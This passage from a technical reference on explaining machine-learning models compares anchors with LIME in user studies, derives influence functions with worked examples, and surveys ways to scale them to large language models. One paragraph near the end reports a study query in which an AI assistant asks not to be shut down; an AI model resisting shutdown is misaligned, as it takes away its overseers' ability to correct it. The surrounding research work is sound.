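Anchors almost eliminated wrong predictions but did not increase the number of right ones on either dataset. The students mainly learned when not to guess, though a second anchor made them answer more often. On the income data, students with two anchors had about 54 right and 8 wrong, while those with two LIME explanations had 71 right and 8 wrong. On the recidivism data, anchors did better in the second round, with 43 right and 2 wrong, compared with 46 right and 17 wrong for LIME.

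Anchors were also quicker to use. Students took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction with one anchor, compared with 9 to 29 seconds with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. However, the students always made predictions without explanations first, so some of their improvement with explanations may have come from practice.

### A less favourable test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a different design and found no clear benefit from anchors. They tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics, using film reviews and the adult income data. In one test, the students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs, then repeated the predictions after studying the same examples with explanations. In the other test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and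 predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

The table shows how much anchors changed the students' accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The first two rows group the answers by type of data and the last two by type of test.

| Answers | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
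| Income data | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| New inputs | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Altered inputs | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

All four intervals include zero. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by a statistically significant 11.3 points, but this is also weak evidence. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons for the five methods, and two reached significance at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one.

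Three differences from the 2018 study probably explain much of the contrast:

- The students had to make a prediction for every input, so they gained nothing by recognizing when a rule did not apply.
- Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs on which the model was right and wrong. In the 2018 study, a student could do well by guessing the true answer whenever the model was usually right.
- The comparison was with the same examples without explanations, which separates the effect of the explanations from that of the examples themselves.

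We should expect only a small gain in accuracy when people have to answer every question. Suppose students are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations, and their anchors cover a fifth of the new cases. If they are right 97 per cent of the time on that fifth and do no better on the rest, their overall accuracy rises by 5.4 points. Hase and Bansal measured a similar gain of 5 points on the income data, but their study was too small to distinguish it from zero. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about three times as many responses.

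Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate the explanations. The ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped with altered inputs, so the preference for anchors in the 2018 study is weak evidence that anchors work better.

Anyone testing anchors on their own staff should first decide whether "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. A loan officer who can pass unclear cases to a colleague benefits from making fewer mistakes, even if she doesn't predict more of the model's decisions correctly. Someone who has to predict every decision needs enough anchors to cover most of them. In either case, the test should record right, wrong and missing answers separately, and compare the results with those from people who saw the same examples without the rules.

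## Deriving and computing an influence score

Influence scores, the other kind of explanation, estimate the leave-one-out effect from a derivative of the fitted parameters.

### From one extra weight to a formula

Let L(*z*, θ) be the loss on a training example *z* at parameters θ, and R(θ) the average loss over all *n* training examples. Training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimize R.

Every example has a weight of 1/*n* in this average. Suppose someone adds a small extra weight ε to one example *z*. The best parameters then shift to a new value θ(ε), which minimizes

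R(θ) + ε L(*z*, θ)

Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the example's weight, which amounts to deleting it. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left-hand side with respect to ε is also zero. The product rule and the chain rule give

[ ∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(*z*, θ(ε)) ] · dθ/dε + ∇L(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0, the second term in the brackets vanishes and the first is the Hessian H at θ̂. Solving for the derivative gives

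dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

where ∇L(*z*) is the gradient at θ̂. Multiplying this rate by −1/*n* gives the estimated change in the parameters when *z* is deleted, (1/*n*) H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*). By the chain rule, the loss on the query example *q* then changes by about

(1/*n*) ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The raised T stands for a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

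### One sign convention

In this reference, the last expression is the influence score. The query's loss measures how far the model is from giving the output being explained, such as "default", whether or not that output is correct. The score is positive if deleting the example would raise this loss, which means the example supported the output, and negative if the example counted against it. When the output is a number *Q*, such as a predicted price, the score is −(1/*n*) ∇*Q*ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*), which is positive if the example raised the number.

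Papers differ on the sign and scale of influence scores. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect on the query's loss of adding weight to a training example, so their formula gives supporting examples a negative value. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses that sign and also standardizes the scores across the training set. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) defines influence as the effect of removing training examples, and notes that statisticians usually mean the effect of adding weight. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) writes the extra weight as ε/*n* instead of ε, which divides every value by *n* but leaves the ranking unchanged.

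Scoring the query itself as a training example, with the output being explained as its label, shows which sign a piece of software uses. Another copy of the query would support that output, so under the convention here the score must be positive, provided that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a minimum, an invertible Hessian and a small change in weight. The first two justify treating the parameters as a smooth function of ε, by the implicit function theorem, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues set out. If the gradient changes smoothly and the Hessian H is invertible, then for every ε close enough to zero there is exactly one solution near θ̂, and it moves smoothly as ε changes.

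Koh and Liang assumed a strictly convex loss, which has at most one minimum. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, need only a point where the gradient is zero and H is invertible. If the loss has several minima, the score describes how the minimum reached in training would shift. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) therefore calls classical influence local to a choice of parameters.

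A Hessian can fail to be invertible for reasons as ordinary as a duplicated feature. Suppose a lender's table lists income twice, in dollars and in thousands of dollars. Raising one weight and lowering the other to match leaves every prediction the same, so the loss is flat in that direction and has no unique minimizer. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of H. Damping adds curvature in flat directions, but it also changes the scores, most of all in the directions where the loss was flattest. Neural networks often break the first two assumptions, and a later section covers what their scores mean in that case.

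### A line through three points

The third assumption, that the change is small, is the easiest to test by hand. For example, the one-parameter model *y* = θ*x* can be fitted by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). With a loss of ½(θ*x* − *y*)² for each point, the best value is θ = 23/14 ≈ 1.643, and H is the average of *x*², or 14/3.

At *x* = 3 the line reaches only 4.93, which is 1.07 below the label. The gradient of the loss there is 3 × (−1.07) ≈ −3.21. The estimated change in θ from deleting the point is therefore

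⅓ × (3/14) × (−3.21) ≈ −0.230

Refitting the line to the other two points gives θ = 1, a change of −0.643. The estimate has the right sign but is far too small. The other two points show the same pattern more mildly:

| Deleted point | Estimated change in θ | Change after refitting | Estimate ÷ refit | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.046 | +0.049 | 13/14 | 1/14 |
| (2, 2) | +0.184 | +0.257 | 10/14 | 4/14 |
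| (3, 6) | −0.230 | −0.643 | 5/14 | 9/14 |

In each row, the ratio is exactly one minus the point's leverage, which is how far the fitted value at that point moves when its label rises by one. For example, raising the third label from 6 to 7 would raise the line at *x* = 3 by 9/14. In this model, a point's leverage is its *x*² divided by the sum of all the *x*², so points farther from zero have more leverage.

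Geertsema and Geertsema point out that, to first order, deleting a point has the same effect as moving its label onto the model's fit. In the example, changing the label from 6 to 4.93 lowers θ by exactly 0.230. But this also lowers the line to 4.24 at *x* = 3, so the label is still above the line and pulls it up. Moving the label down to 4.24 lowers θ by another 9/14 of 0.230, the next move by 9/14 of that, and so on. These steps add up to 0.230 ÷ (1 − 9/14) = 0.643, but the influence function includes only the first.

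The same gap is visible in the derivation. The term ε∇²L(*z*) vanished at ε = 0, so the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, even though deleting the point also removes its curvature. The sum of *x*² is 14 with the third point and 5 without it. Dividing the gradient of −3.21 by 14 gives −0.230, and dividing it by 5 gives −0.643. The second calculation, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, is called a Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that this step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, so the difference in curvature accounts for the whole error in this example.

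The model's prediction at *x* = 4 is 6.57. Deleting the third point should lower it by an estimated 0.92, but refitting lowers it by 2.57, so the ratio is again 5/14. The error can be different for other outputs. For the loss at *x* = 4 against a true label of 4, the estimated fall is 2.36 and the actual fall is 3.31, a ratio of 0.71. This ratio is closer to 1 because the loss flattens as it approaches zero, which offsets part of the error in θ.

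### Why the gap shrinks with more data

The three leverages add up to one, the number of parameters in the model. In an ordinary linear regression with *p* independent features and *n* examples, they add up to *p*, so the average leverage is *p*/*n*. If each of the three points appeared 100 times, one copy of (3, 6) would have a leverage of 9/1,400. Deleting that copy would change θ by an estimated −0.002296, and refitting would give −0.002311, a difference of 0.6 per cent. In the first section's mean of five numbers, each number has a leverage of 1/5, so the estimate of 0.8 was four fifths of the true change.

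A large data set therefore does not guarantee accurate influence estimates if the model also has many parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested logistic regressions on several data sets, including film reviews with 512 features and 40,000 examples and a spam filter with 3,294 features and 4,137 emails. Without a penalty on large weights, the average leverage would be about 0.01 for the reviews and 0.8 for the emails. Their models had a mild penalty, which lowers these values, but influence functions still typically underestimated the effect of deleting data.

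To correct this, they divide each example's estimated effect by one minus its leverage, using a version of leverage adapted to logistic regression. The corrected estimates were close to the results of retraining and added negligible running time, so there is little reason not to make this correction for a logistic regression. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added a wrongly labelled picture to the training data, the ordinary influence function tended to understate how much removing it would change the prediction, and the corrected version came much closer.

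In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove how fast the error shrinks for logistic regression with normally distributed features. When the number of features *d* is small compared with √*n*, the typical error in the parameters after deleting one example is proportional to *d*^1.5/*n*² for the influence function and *d*/*n*² for a Newton step, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the Newton step is about ten times as accurate. Doubling the amount of data cuts both errors to about a quarter.

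### Deleting several examples

One can estimate the effect of deleting a group of examples by adding up their scores. The sum doesn't account for similar examples, which keep the fit from changing much when only one of them is deleted. If the point (3, 6) appears twice in the small data set, the two estimates add up to a change in θ of −0.17, but refitting without both copies changes θ by −0.78.

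Koh and colleagues tested such sums on five data sets. For each, they built 1,700 groups of related training examples, containing from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the data, and retrained a logistic regression without each group. The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the actual effects, but were usually too small. They were not consistently too small for groups whose removal was expected to lower the loss on a test example. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the estimates do not fall short, so an estimate is not a guaranteed minimum for a group's actual effect.

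### Correcting a record instead of deleting it

A lender who finds a wrong label may prefer to correct it. Koh and Liang treat this as removing weight from the old record and adding the same weight to the new one, so the estimated change in the parameters is

−(1/*n*) H⁻¹ [ ∇L(new record) − ∇L(old record) ]

Suppose the 6 in the third point was a typing error for 3. The formula gives a change in θ of −0.643, and refitting gives the same result. The estimate is exact because the curvature depends only on the *x* values, which the correction doesn't change.

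The score for deletion is a poor guide to the effect of correcting a training label. A training example that the model fits exactly has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero. That is right for deletion, since the other examples alone would produce the same fit, but changing the example's label would still change the predictions. Geertsema and Geertsema tested this on Californian house prices, in which every value above $500,000 is recorded as $500,001. They estimated how a small neural network's predictions would change if these capped values were 5 to 50 per cent higher. Estimates based on changing the labels matched the retrained model with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, compared with 0.21 to 0.27 for estimates using weights from the deletion formula.

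### What makes a score large

For a logistic regression with two classes, the score has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the label of the training example, and *p*_q the probability that it gives to the output being explained. If the two labels are the same, the score is

(1/*n*) (1 − *p*_q) (1 − *p*) *x*_qᵀ H⁻¹ *x*

where *x*_q and *x* are the features of the query and of the training example. If the labels differ, the score has a minus sign.

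The factor 1 − *p* gives more influence to examples that the model fits badly. If a loan defaulted when the model had put the risk at 5 per cent, the factor is 0.95. If the model had put the risk at 95 per cent, the factor would be 0.05. With the same features, the first default would therefore have 19 times the score of the second.

The factor *x*_qᵀ H⁻¹ *x* measures similarity, but unlike a search for the nearest training examples, it gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little, because few other examples constrain the parameters there. Koh and Liang showed why this matters with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, by computing influence on the loss for a picture of a 7 with and without H⁻¹. Without it, every 7 in the training data appeared to help and every 1 appeared to harm, because pixel values are never negative. When H⁻¹ was included, many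 of the harmful pictures were 7s that the model treated as very different from the test picture. For any model, leaving out H⁻¹ reduces the score to a dot product of two gradients, which ignores how the rest of the data constrain the parameters. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that other researchers have used this simpler quantity to explain outputs.

### Solving for the score without the Hessian

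A lender's logistic regression with 30 weights has a Hessian of 30 rows and 30 columns, which a computer can invert almost instantly. For a model with *p* parameters trained on *n* examples, computing and inverting the Hessian takes a number of operations proportional to *np*² + *p*³. A network with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each.

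Koh and Liang avoided this matrix in two ways. They began by choosing the order of multiplication. Computing H⁻¹∇L(*z*) for each training example would mean solving a separate system of equations for every one of them. Because H is symmetric, one can instead solve a single system for the query,

H*s* = ∇L(*q*)

and then take the dot product of *s* with each training gradient. The same *s* serves for the whole training set.

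Koh and Liang also solved this system without writing H down, using methods that need only the product of H with a given list of numbers *v*. This Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *v*. Standard machine-learning software can compute it exactly, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Koh and Liang tried two methods that use these products.

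**Conjugate gradients** turns the system into a minimization problem. The solution *s* is the list *t* that minimizes ½*t*ᵀH*t* − ∇L(*q*)ᵀ*t*. Each step improves *t* using one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. In exact arithmetic the method finishes after at most *p* steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

**Stochastic estimation** uses one random training example per step instead of the whole set. Starting from *s* = *v*, where *v* is the query's gradient, it repeats

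new *s* = *v* + *s* − H*ᵢs*

where H*ᵢ* is the Hessian of the loss on the sampled example. If *s* stops changing on average, then H*s* = *v*, which is the system to solve.

For the line through three points, if the output is the prediction at *x* = 4, then *v* = 4 and the correct answer is *s* = 4 ÷ (14/3) = 0.857. The curvatures of the three points are 1, 4 and 9. The steps only converge if the curvatures are at most 1, so we divide them by 10 and divide the final answer by 10 as well. If each step uses the average scaled curvature of 0.467, *s* goes from 4 to 6.13, 7.27 and 7.88, and reaches 8.56 after ten steps, which gives 0.856. With randomly sampled points, *s* fluctuates around these values, so Koh and Liang repeated the procedure several times and averaged the results.

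These methods made it possible to compute influence scores for models whose Hessians are too large to store, but very large models still require a lot of computation. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that an iterative solver may need thousands of steps, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. The next section describes the approximations that replace the solver.

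For small models, forming the Hessian is still reasonable. Geertsema and Geertsema formed it for a network with 3,841 parameters and a million training examples. Setup took less than five minutes on one graphics card, and computing a prediction's sensitivity to all million labels then took under 0.2 seconds. Influence scores use the same system of equations, so they should take about as long.

### The 2017 comparisons with retraining

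Koh and Liang compared their scores with real leave-one-out effects on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their first model was a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest scores in either direction, and retrained the model with each one left out, one at a time. The estimated and actual changes in the loss matched closely.

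Stochastic estimation was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps each. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, each computed on a single image, which is less than one pass through the training set. Even a single repeat identified the most influential images, though with more noise.

This was a favourable case because the loss was convex, the penalty on large weights made the Hessian invertible, and there were seven images for every parameter. The test also covered only images with large scores, so it could not reveal influential images that the method had missed.

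The second model was a small, 2,616-parameter convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. After 500,000 steps of training on a tenth of the data, it had still not reached a minimum and its loss did not curve upwards in every direction, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in the loss was 0.86.

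That result encouraged later work on neural networks, but the test was narrow. After deleting an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of restarting from random ones, so the comparison left out the variation between independent training runs. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be just as high if every estimate were half the true size.

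Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the others. A straight line has no curvature, so the Hessian contained almost no information about the data, and the scores were much too large. They kept the trained model but computed the scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, and these scores had a 0.95 correlation with the results of retraining. Influence scores can therefore sometimes work for a loss with a corner, if a smooth curve can approximate it.

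### The procedure

The calculation has five steps. The numbers are for the line through three points and its prediction at *x* = 4.

1. **Choose the output to explain.** It can be any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. *IF-CPS* (2026), for example, defines three alternatives to the usual prediction loss for systems that control physical equipment. A bare label such as "refuse" doesn't work, because a tiny change in the parameters almost never alters it. Use its loss or its probability instead. With two classes and one output score, both give the same ranking. Here the output is the predicted value, 6.57.
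2. **Compute its gradient** with respect to the parameters, at their trained values. Here it is 4.
3. **Solve one linear system**, H*s* = gradient, and record the damping if there is any. Here *s* = 0.857.
4. **Take the dot product** of *s* with the loss gradient of every training example. Divide by *n*, and reverse the sign unless the output is a loss. Here the scores are −0.18 for (1, 1), −0.73 for (2, 2) and +0.92 for (3, 6).
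5. **Rank the examples**, and keep both ends of the list. Here the third point raised the prediction and the other two lowered it. The scores add up to zero, as they do at the minimum of any loss without a separate penalty term, because the training gradients cancel there. A score is therefore not a percentage share of the prediction.

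## Making influence scores affordable for large models

A language model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far more than any computer can store. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes 14 GB, so the gradients of a million training examples take 14 million GB. Compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers reduces that total to about 131 GB, which fits on a laptop.

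### Where the costs arise

An influence calculation requires fitting the curvature, computing the training gradients, storing them, and answering each new query. Reducing the compute or storage needed for one step often increases the amount needed for another.

Fitting the curvature takes one or more passes over the training data, or a sample of it, but is needed only once per model. Computing the gradients to be scored takes another pass. Grosse and colleagues point out that for a whole pretraining corpus, this pass would cost as much as pretraining, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars. The pass is more manageable for fine-tuning data. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) needed about 68 hours on one H200 graphics card to process 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples, they needed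 at least 180 hours on two cards. They cut long examples to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) for OLMo and 512 for Apertus.

With the training gradients stored on disk, each later query takes one new gradient and a comparison with the stored ones, instead of another pass over the data. Storing full-size gradients doesn't help, however, because according to Grosse and colleagues, reading them from disk is slower than computing them again.

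### Ignoring the curvature

The simplest method, gradient similarity, leaves out the inverse Hessian and keeps only the dot product of the query's gradient with each training gradient. TracIn (2020) adds up these dot products over several checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, so it needs a pass over the data for each checkpoint. Like other methods that follow the training run, it assumes the simplest form of gradient descent. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that this assumption reduces accuracy when the optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice today.

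Li and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to measure how much accuracy each shortcut loses. They retrained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) 100 times, each time on a random half of its training data. For each half, they added up the influence scores of its passages to predict how well the retrained model would do on a query. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

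Gradient similarity had an LDS of only 0.06, while a method that used equally compressed gradients but corrected for curvature reached 0.31. Gradient similarity probably scored lower because a few directions in which many examples have large gradients dominate the dot product when the inverse Hessian isn't there to shrink them.

### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model before that was an image model with 300 million. They used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies the Hessian in four steps:

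1. **Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix.** This matrix treats the network's outputs as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. It never has negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible.
2. **Treat each layer separately.** This ignores how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another.
3. **Split each layer's matrix into two factors.** For one token, the gradient of the weight from input *i* to output *j* is *aᵢ* × *sⱼ*, where *aᵢ* is the activation of the input and *sⱼ* is the gradient at the output. If the activations and output gradients are independent, one can average them separately. One matrix, A, then holds the averages of *aᵢaₖ* for every pair of inputs, and another, S, holds the averages of *sⱼsₗ* for every pair of outputs.
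4. **Correct the eigenvalues.** The eigenvectors of A and S define a set of directions for the layer's weights. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each of them from the data.

Without the last step, the method is called K-FAC. It saves computation because inverting the two small matrices also inverts the large one. If V is a layer's gradient, with a row for each output and a column for each input, multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

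For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, and *a* and *s* are both 2 in half of the examples and 0 in the other half. The averages of *a*² and *s*² are both 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 2 × 2 = 4. But the squared gradient, (*as*)², is 16 in half of the examples, so its average is 8. K-FAC's estimate is half the correct value because it doesn't account for *a* and *s* being large in the same examples. Without damping, this would double every influence score. EK-FAC uses the measured value of 8, but it can't correct the directions if the ones derived from A and S are wrong.

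For a layer with *M* inputs and *P* outputs, EK-FAC stores *M*² + *P*² + *MP* numbers. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 11,008 outputs has 45 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would have 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, while EK-FAC stores 183 million, about four times the number of weights. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues had to divide the layers into smaller blocks to save memory. They also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters. Because this leaves out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, their scores probably miss some of the influence.

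In tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative solver and orders of magnitude faster at applying the inverse curvature, although the tests did not involve ordinary retraining. Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, the influence score is a sum with one term per layer, and these terms show which layers a training example affected.

### Whether better curvature gives better scores

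*Better Hessians Matter* compared these approximations on networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. The networks classified 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, with 1,617 images for training, and each setting took about 5,000 retrainings. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by the approximation that treats each layer separately, then EK-FAC and K-FAC.

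The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total fall in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Simplification | Share of the fall after 10 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian | 72% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 13% | 47% |
| Two factors, with corrected eigenvalues | −2% | 9% |
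| No eigenvalue correction | 18% | 39% |

Early in training, most of the loss of accuracy came from using the Gauss–Newton matrix. After long training, this step had little effect, and treating the layers separately caused almost half of the loss. The eigenvalue correction mattered at both stages. But the differences between methods narrowed as training went on, and results from networks only 16 units wide may not apply to language models.

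The evidence from language models is less clear. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested whether they could use influence scores to find training sentences with a known property. The eigenvalue correction brought no clear improvement, so they used K-FAC, which needs one fewer pass over the data. They worked with compressed gradients, which may have hidden some of the correction's benefit.

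A poor estimate of the curvature can be worse than none. In a test reported in *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026), gradient similarity scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 at finding toxic training examples, while DataInf, which corrects for curvature, scored 0.15. Correcting for curvature is worthwhile for predicting the results of retraining, but gradient similarity is a sensible first choice for finding examples of a known kind, since it takes less computation and may work just as well.

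### Compressing the gradients

EK-FAC makes the curvature feasible to compute but leaves the gradients at full size. Random projection compresses them by multiplying each one by a matrix of random numbers. Dot products between the compressed gradients stay close to those between the originals, and the approximation improves with the number of values kept. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, projects the whole gradient as one long list.

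For a large layer, the random matrix itself becomes too big. Compressing the 45 million gradient entries of the layer above to 2,752 numbers would take a matrix with 124 billion entries. LoGra and TrackStar, both from 2024, instead use two small matrices with 1.1 million random entries in total. One reduces the 4,096 inputs to 32 numbers and the other reduces the 11,008 outputs to 86, which gives 32 × 86 = 2,752 numbers. The software can project the activations and output gradients before multiplying them, so it never has to form the full gradient.

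LoGra then computes a damped Gauss–Newton matrix for each layer from the compressed gradients. With 2,752 numbers per layer, this matrix has 7.6 million entries and is easy to invert. Keeping more numbers improves the scores, but doubling them quadruples the matrix's size. Li and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 100,000 numbers per layer.

TrackStar processes each gradient in four steps:

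1. Rescale the gradient with the running average of squared gradients that the optimizer keeps for each parameter, so that parameters with habitually large gradients count for less.
2. Compress each layer's gradient with the two random matrices.
3. Correct for curvature, using a matrix that combines the compressed gradients of the training examples and of the queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they all have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
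4. Scale the result to a length of 1, and take the dot product with the query's gradient after the same treatment.

The last step keeps training examples with unusually large gradients from appearing at the top of every list. But it also turns the score into a cosine similarity, which no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change if the example were removed. So TrackStar is better suited to finding the sources of a fact than to estimating the effect of deleting a record.

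### Storing two short lists instead of a table

Li and colleagues propose LoRIF, which compresses LoGra's output further. It approximates a layer's 32 × 86 table of compressed gradient values by multiplying a list of 32 numbers by a list of 86. Storing the two lists takes 118 numbers instead of 2,752. Using several pairs of lists improves the approximation but takes more space.

LoRIF also avoids the large curvature matrix by keeping only the *r* directions with the highest curvature. If *q* and *z* are the compressed gradients of the query and the training example, *qᵢ* and *zᵢ* their components in direction *i*, σ*ᵢ*² the curvature in that direction and λ the damping, the score is proportional to

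*q* · *z* − Σ [σ*ᵢ*² / (σ*ᵢ*² + λ)] *qᵢzᵢ*

where the sum runs over the *r* directions. In a direction whose curvature is much greater than λ, the fraction is close to 1 and the direction almost drops out of the score. With *r* = 0, only gradient similarity remains.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small by scoring 487 queries against 232,585 training passages.

| Method | Storage (GiB) | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
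|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoRIF, large store | 511 | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoGra, large store | 575 | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 575 | 241 seconds | 0.26 |
| Gradient similarity | 575 | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
| LoRIF, small store | 4.1 | 2.9 seconds | 0.14 |
| LoGra, small store | 36 | 16 seconds | 0.14 |

EK-FAC was the most accurate and needed the least storage, but it took 20 hours because it recomputed every training gradient. Preparation took 7 hours for EK-FAC, 6 hours for the large LoRIF store and 37 minutes for the large LoGra store.

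Most of LoRIF's accuracy loss comes from storing one pair of lists per layer instead of the full table of compressed gradients. This cut storage from 2,298 to 17 GiB but lowered the LDS from 0.35 to 0.21. The method is still useful because the storage it saves allows less severe projections.

Repeated retraining takes too much computation for the larger models, so Li and colleagues instead took one training step on the top-ranked examples for a query and measured how much this raised the probability of the query's text. For OLMo 3, the rise was 0.55 per cent with LoGra and a store of 1,639 GiB. With LoRIF, it was 0.50 per cent with 81 GiB and 0.99 per cent with 647 GiB. LoRIF also did better than LoGra on Apertus, where LoRIF's stores took 334 and 1,335 GiB. These results are for fine-tuning data, and no comparable store exists for the pretraining data of a model this large.

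### When fine-tuning changed only a small part of the model

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. For the layer with 45 million weights, a rank-32 adapter has about 483,000 weights, so its gradient is 93 times smaller. The smaller gradients make EK-FAC or projection practical for models that would otherwise be too large. The scores then cover only the fine-tuning data, so we can't use them to trace anything the model learned in pretraining.

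DataInf (2023), a method for such adapters, replaces the inverse of the average curvature with the average of the individual examples' inverses, which a simple formula gives directly. The two can differ greatly. For the line through three points, where the curvatures are 1, 4 and 9, the inverse of the average is 0.21, but the average of the inverses is 0.45. With one parameter, this error only changes the scale of the scores, but with many parameters it varies by direction and can change the ranking, which may explain DataInf's poor result on toxic examples.

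### Searching less data, or searching it once

Computing gradients for fewer training examples also saves time. Grosse and colleagues ranked training texts by the words they shared with the query, giving more weight to rare words, and computed influence only for the top 10,000. Computing 10,000 gradients would take about 19 minutes at the speed measured for OLMo 3, compared with 68 hours for all 2.2 million.

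The drawback of filtering by text search is that it can only find examples that share words with the query. One query that Grosse and colleagues studied was a conversation in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. When they searched without the filter, they found that one of the most influential texts for the 52-billion-parameter model was about a man close to death in a desert, which shares almost no words with the query. They also warn that if two queries give different lists, the difference may come from the filter rather than the influence scores.

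A random sample avoids this bias. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million sentences and kept the proportion of relevant sentences the same as in the full data. But a 1 per cent sample has only a 1 per cent chance of containing any particular example, so it is better for studying what kinds of text matter than for finding the source of one statement.

Many queries can share a single pass over the training data, so each training gradient has to be computed only once, but the gradients of all the queries must fit in memory. Grosse and colleagues corrected each query's gradient for curvature, then compressed it to a rank-32 matrix for each layer. Each compressed gradient takes as little space as the adapter above, so hundreds fit in memory, and the compression barely changed the scores.

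To explain a type of behaviour rather than a single output, one can average the gradients of many query examples and treat the result as one query. This gives exactly the average of the separate scores, as long as the method doesn't rescale gradients to a length of 1.

### Training a small model to imitate the scores

Influcoder uses gradients only to train a small text encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Kachler and colleagues first compute adapter gradients for a sample of training and query examples, then the cosine similarity of each pair. They train the encoder so that ranking the pairs by the similarity of its outputs gives the same order, with extra weight on the most influential examples. After that, scoring a new text takes one run of the encoder and no gradients.

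With an encoder of 68 million parameters, this was 35 times faster than running LoGra on the target model, Qwen3-4B, and 18 times faster than running it on a smaller model from the same family. Even counting the time to train the encoder, the method was faster than LoGra on the smaller model after about 25,000 examples. Each text is stored as 512 numbers, which takes about 1 GB per million texts at two bytes per number.

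The encoder can be no better than the scores it imitates, which ignore curvature. It is also much less accurate on kinds of text missing from its training sample. An investigator should therefore not rely on it to find an unexpected cause of some behaviour, but it could be useful for sorting millions of similar chat messages.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need gradients for the training examples. It makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the query's text more likely and the other to make it less likely. The training examples whose loss differs most between the copies count as the most influential. Each query needs its own pass over the training data, but only to compute losses. The score is an absolute difference, so it doesn't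 show whether an example supported the output or opposed it.

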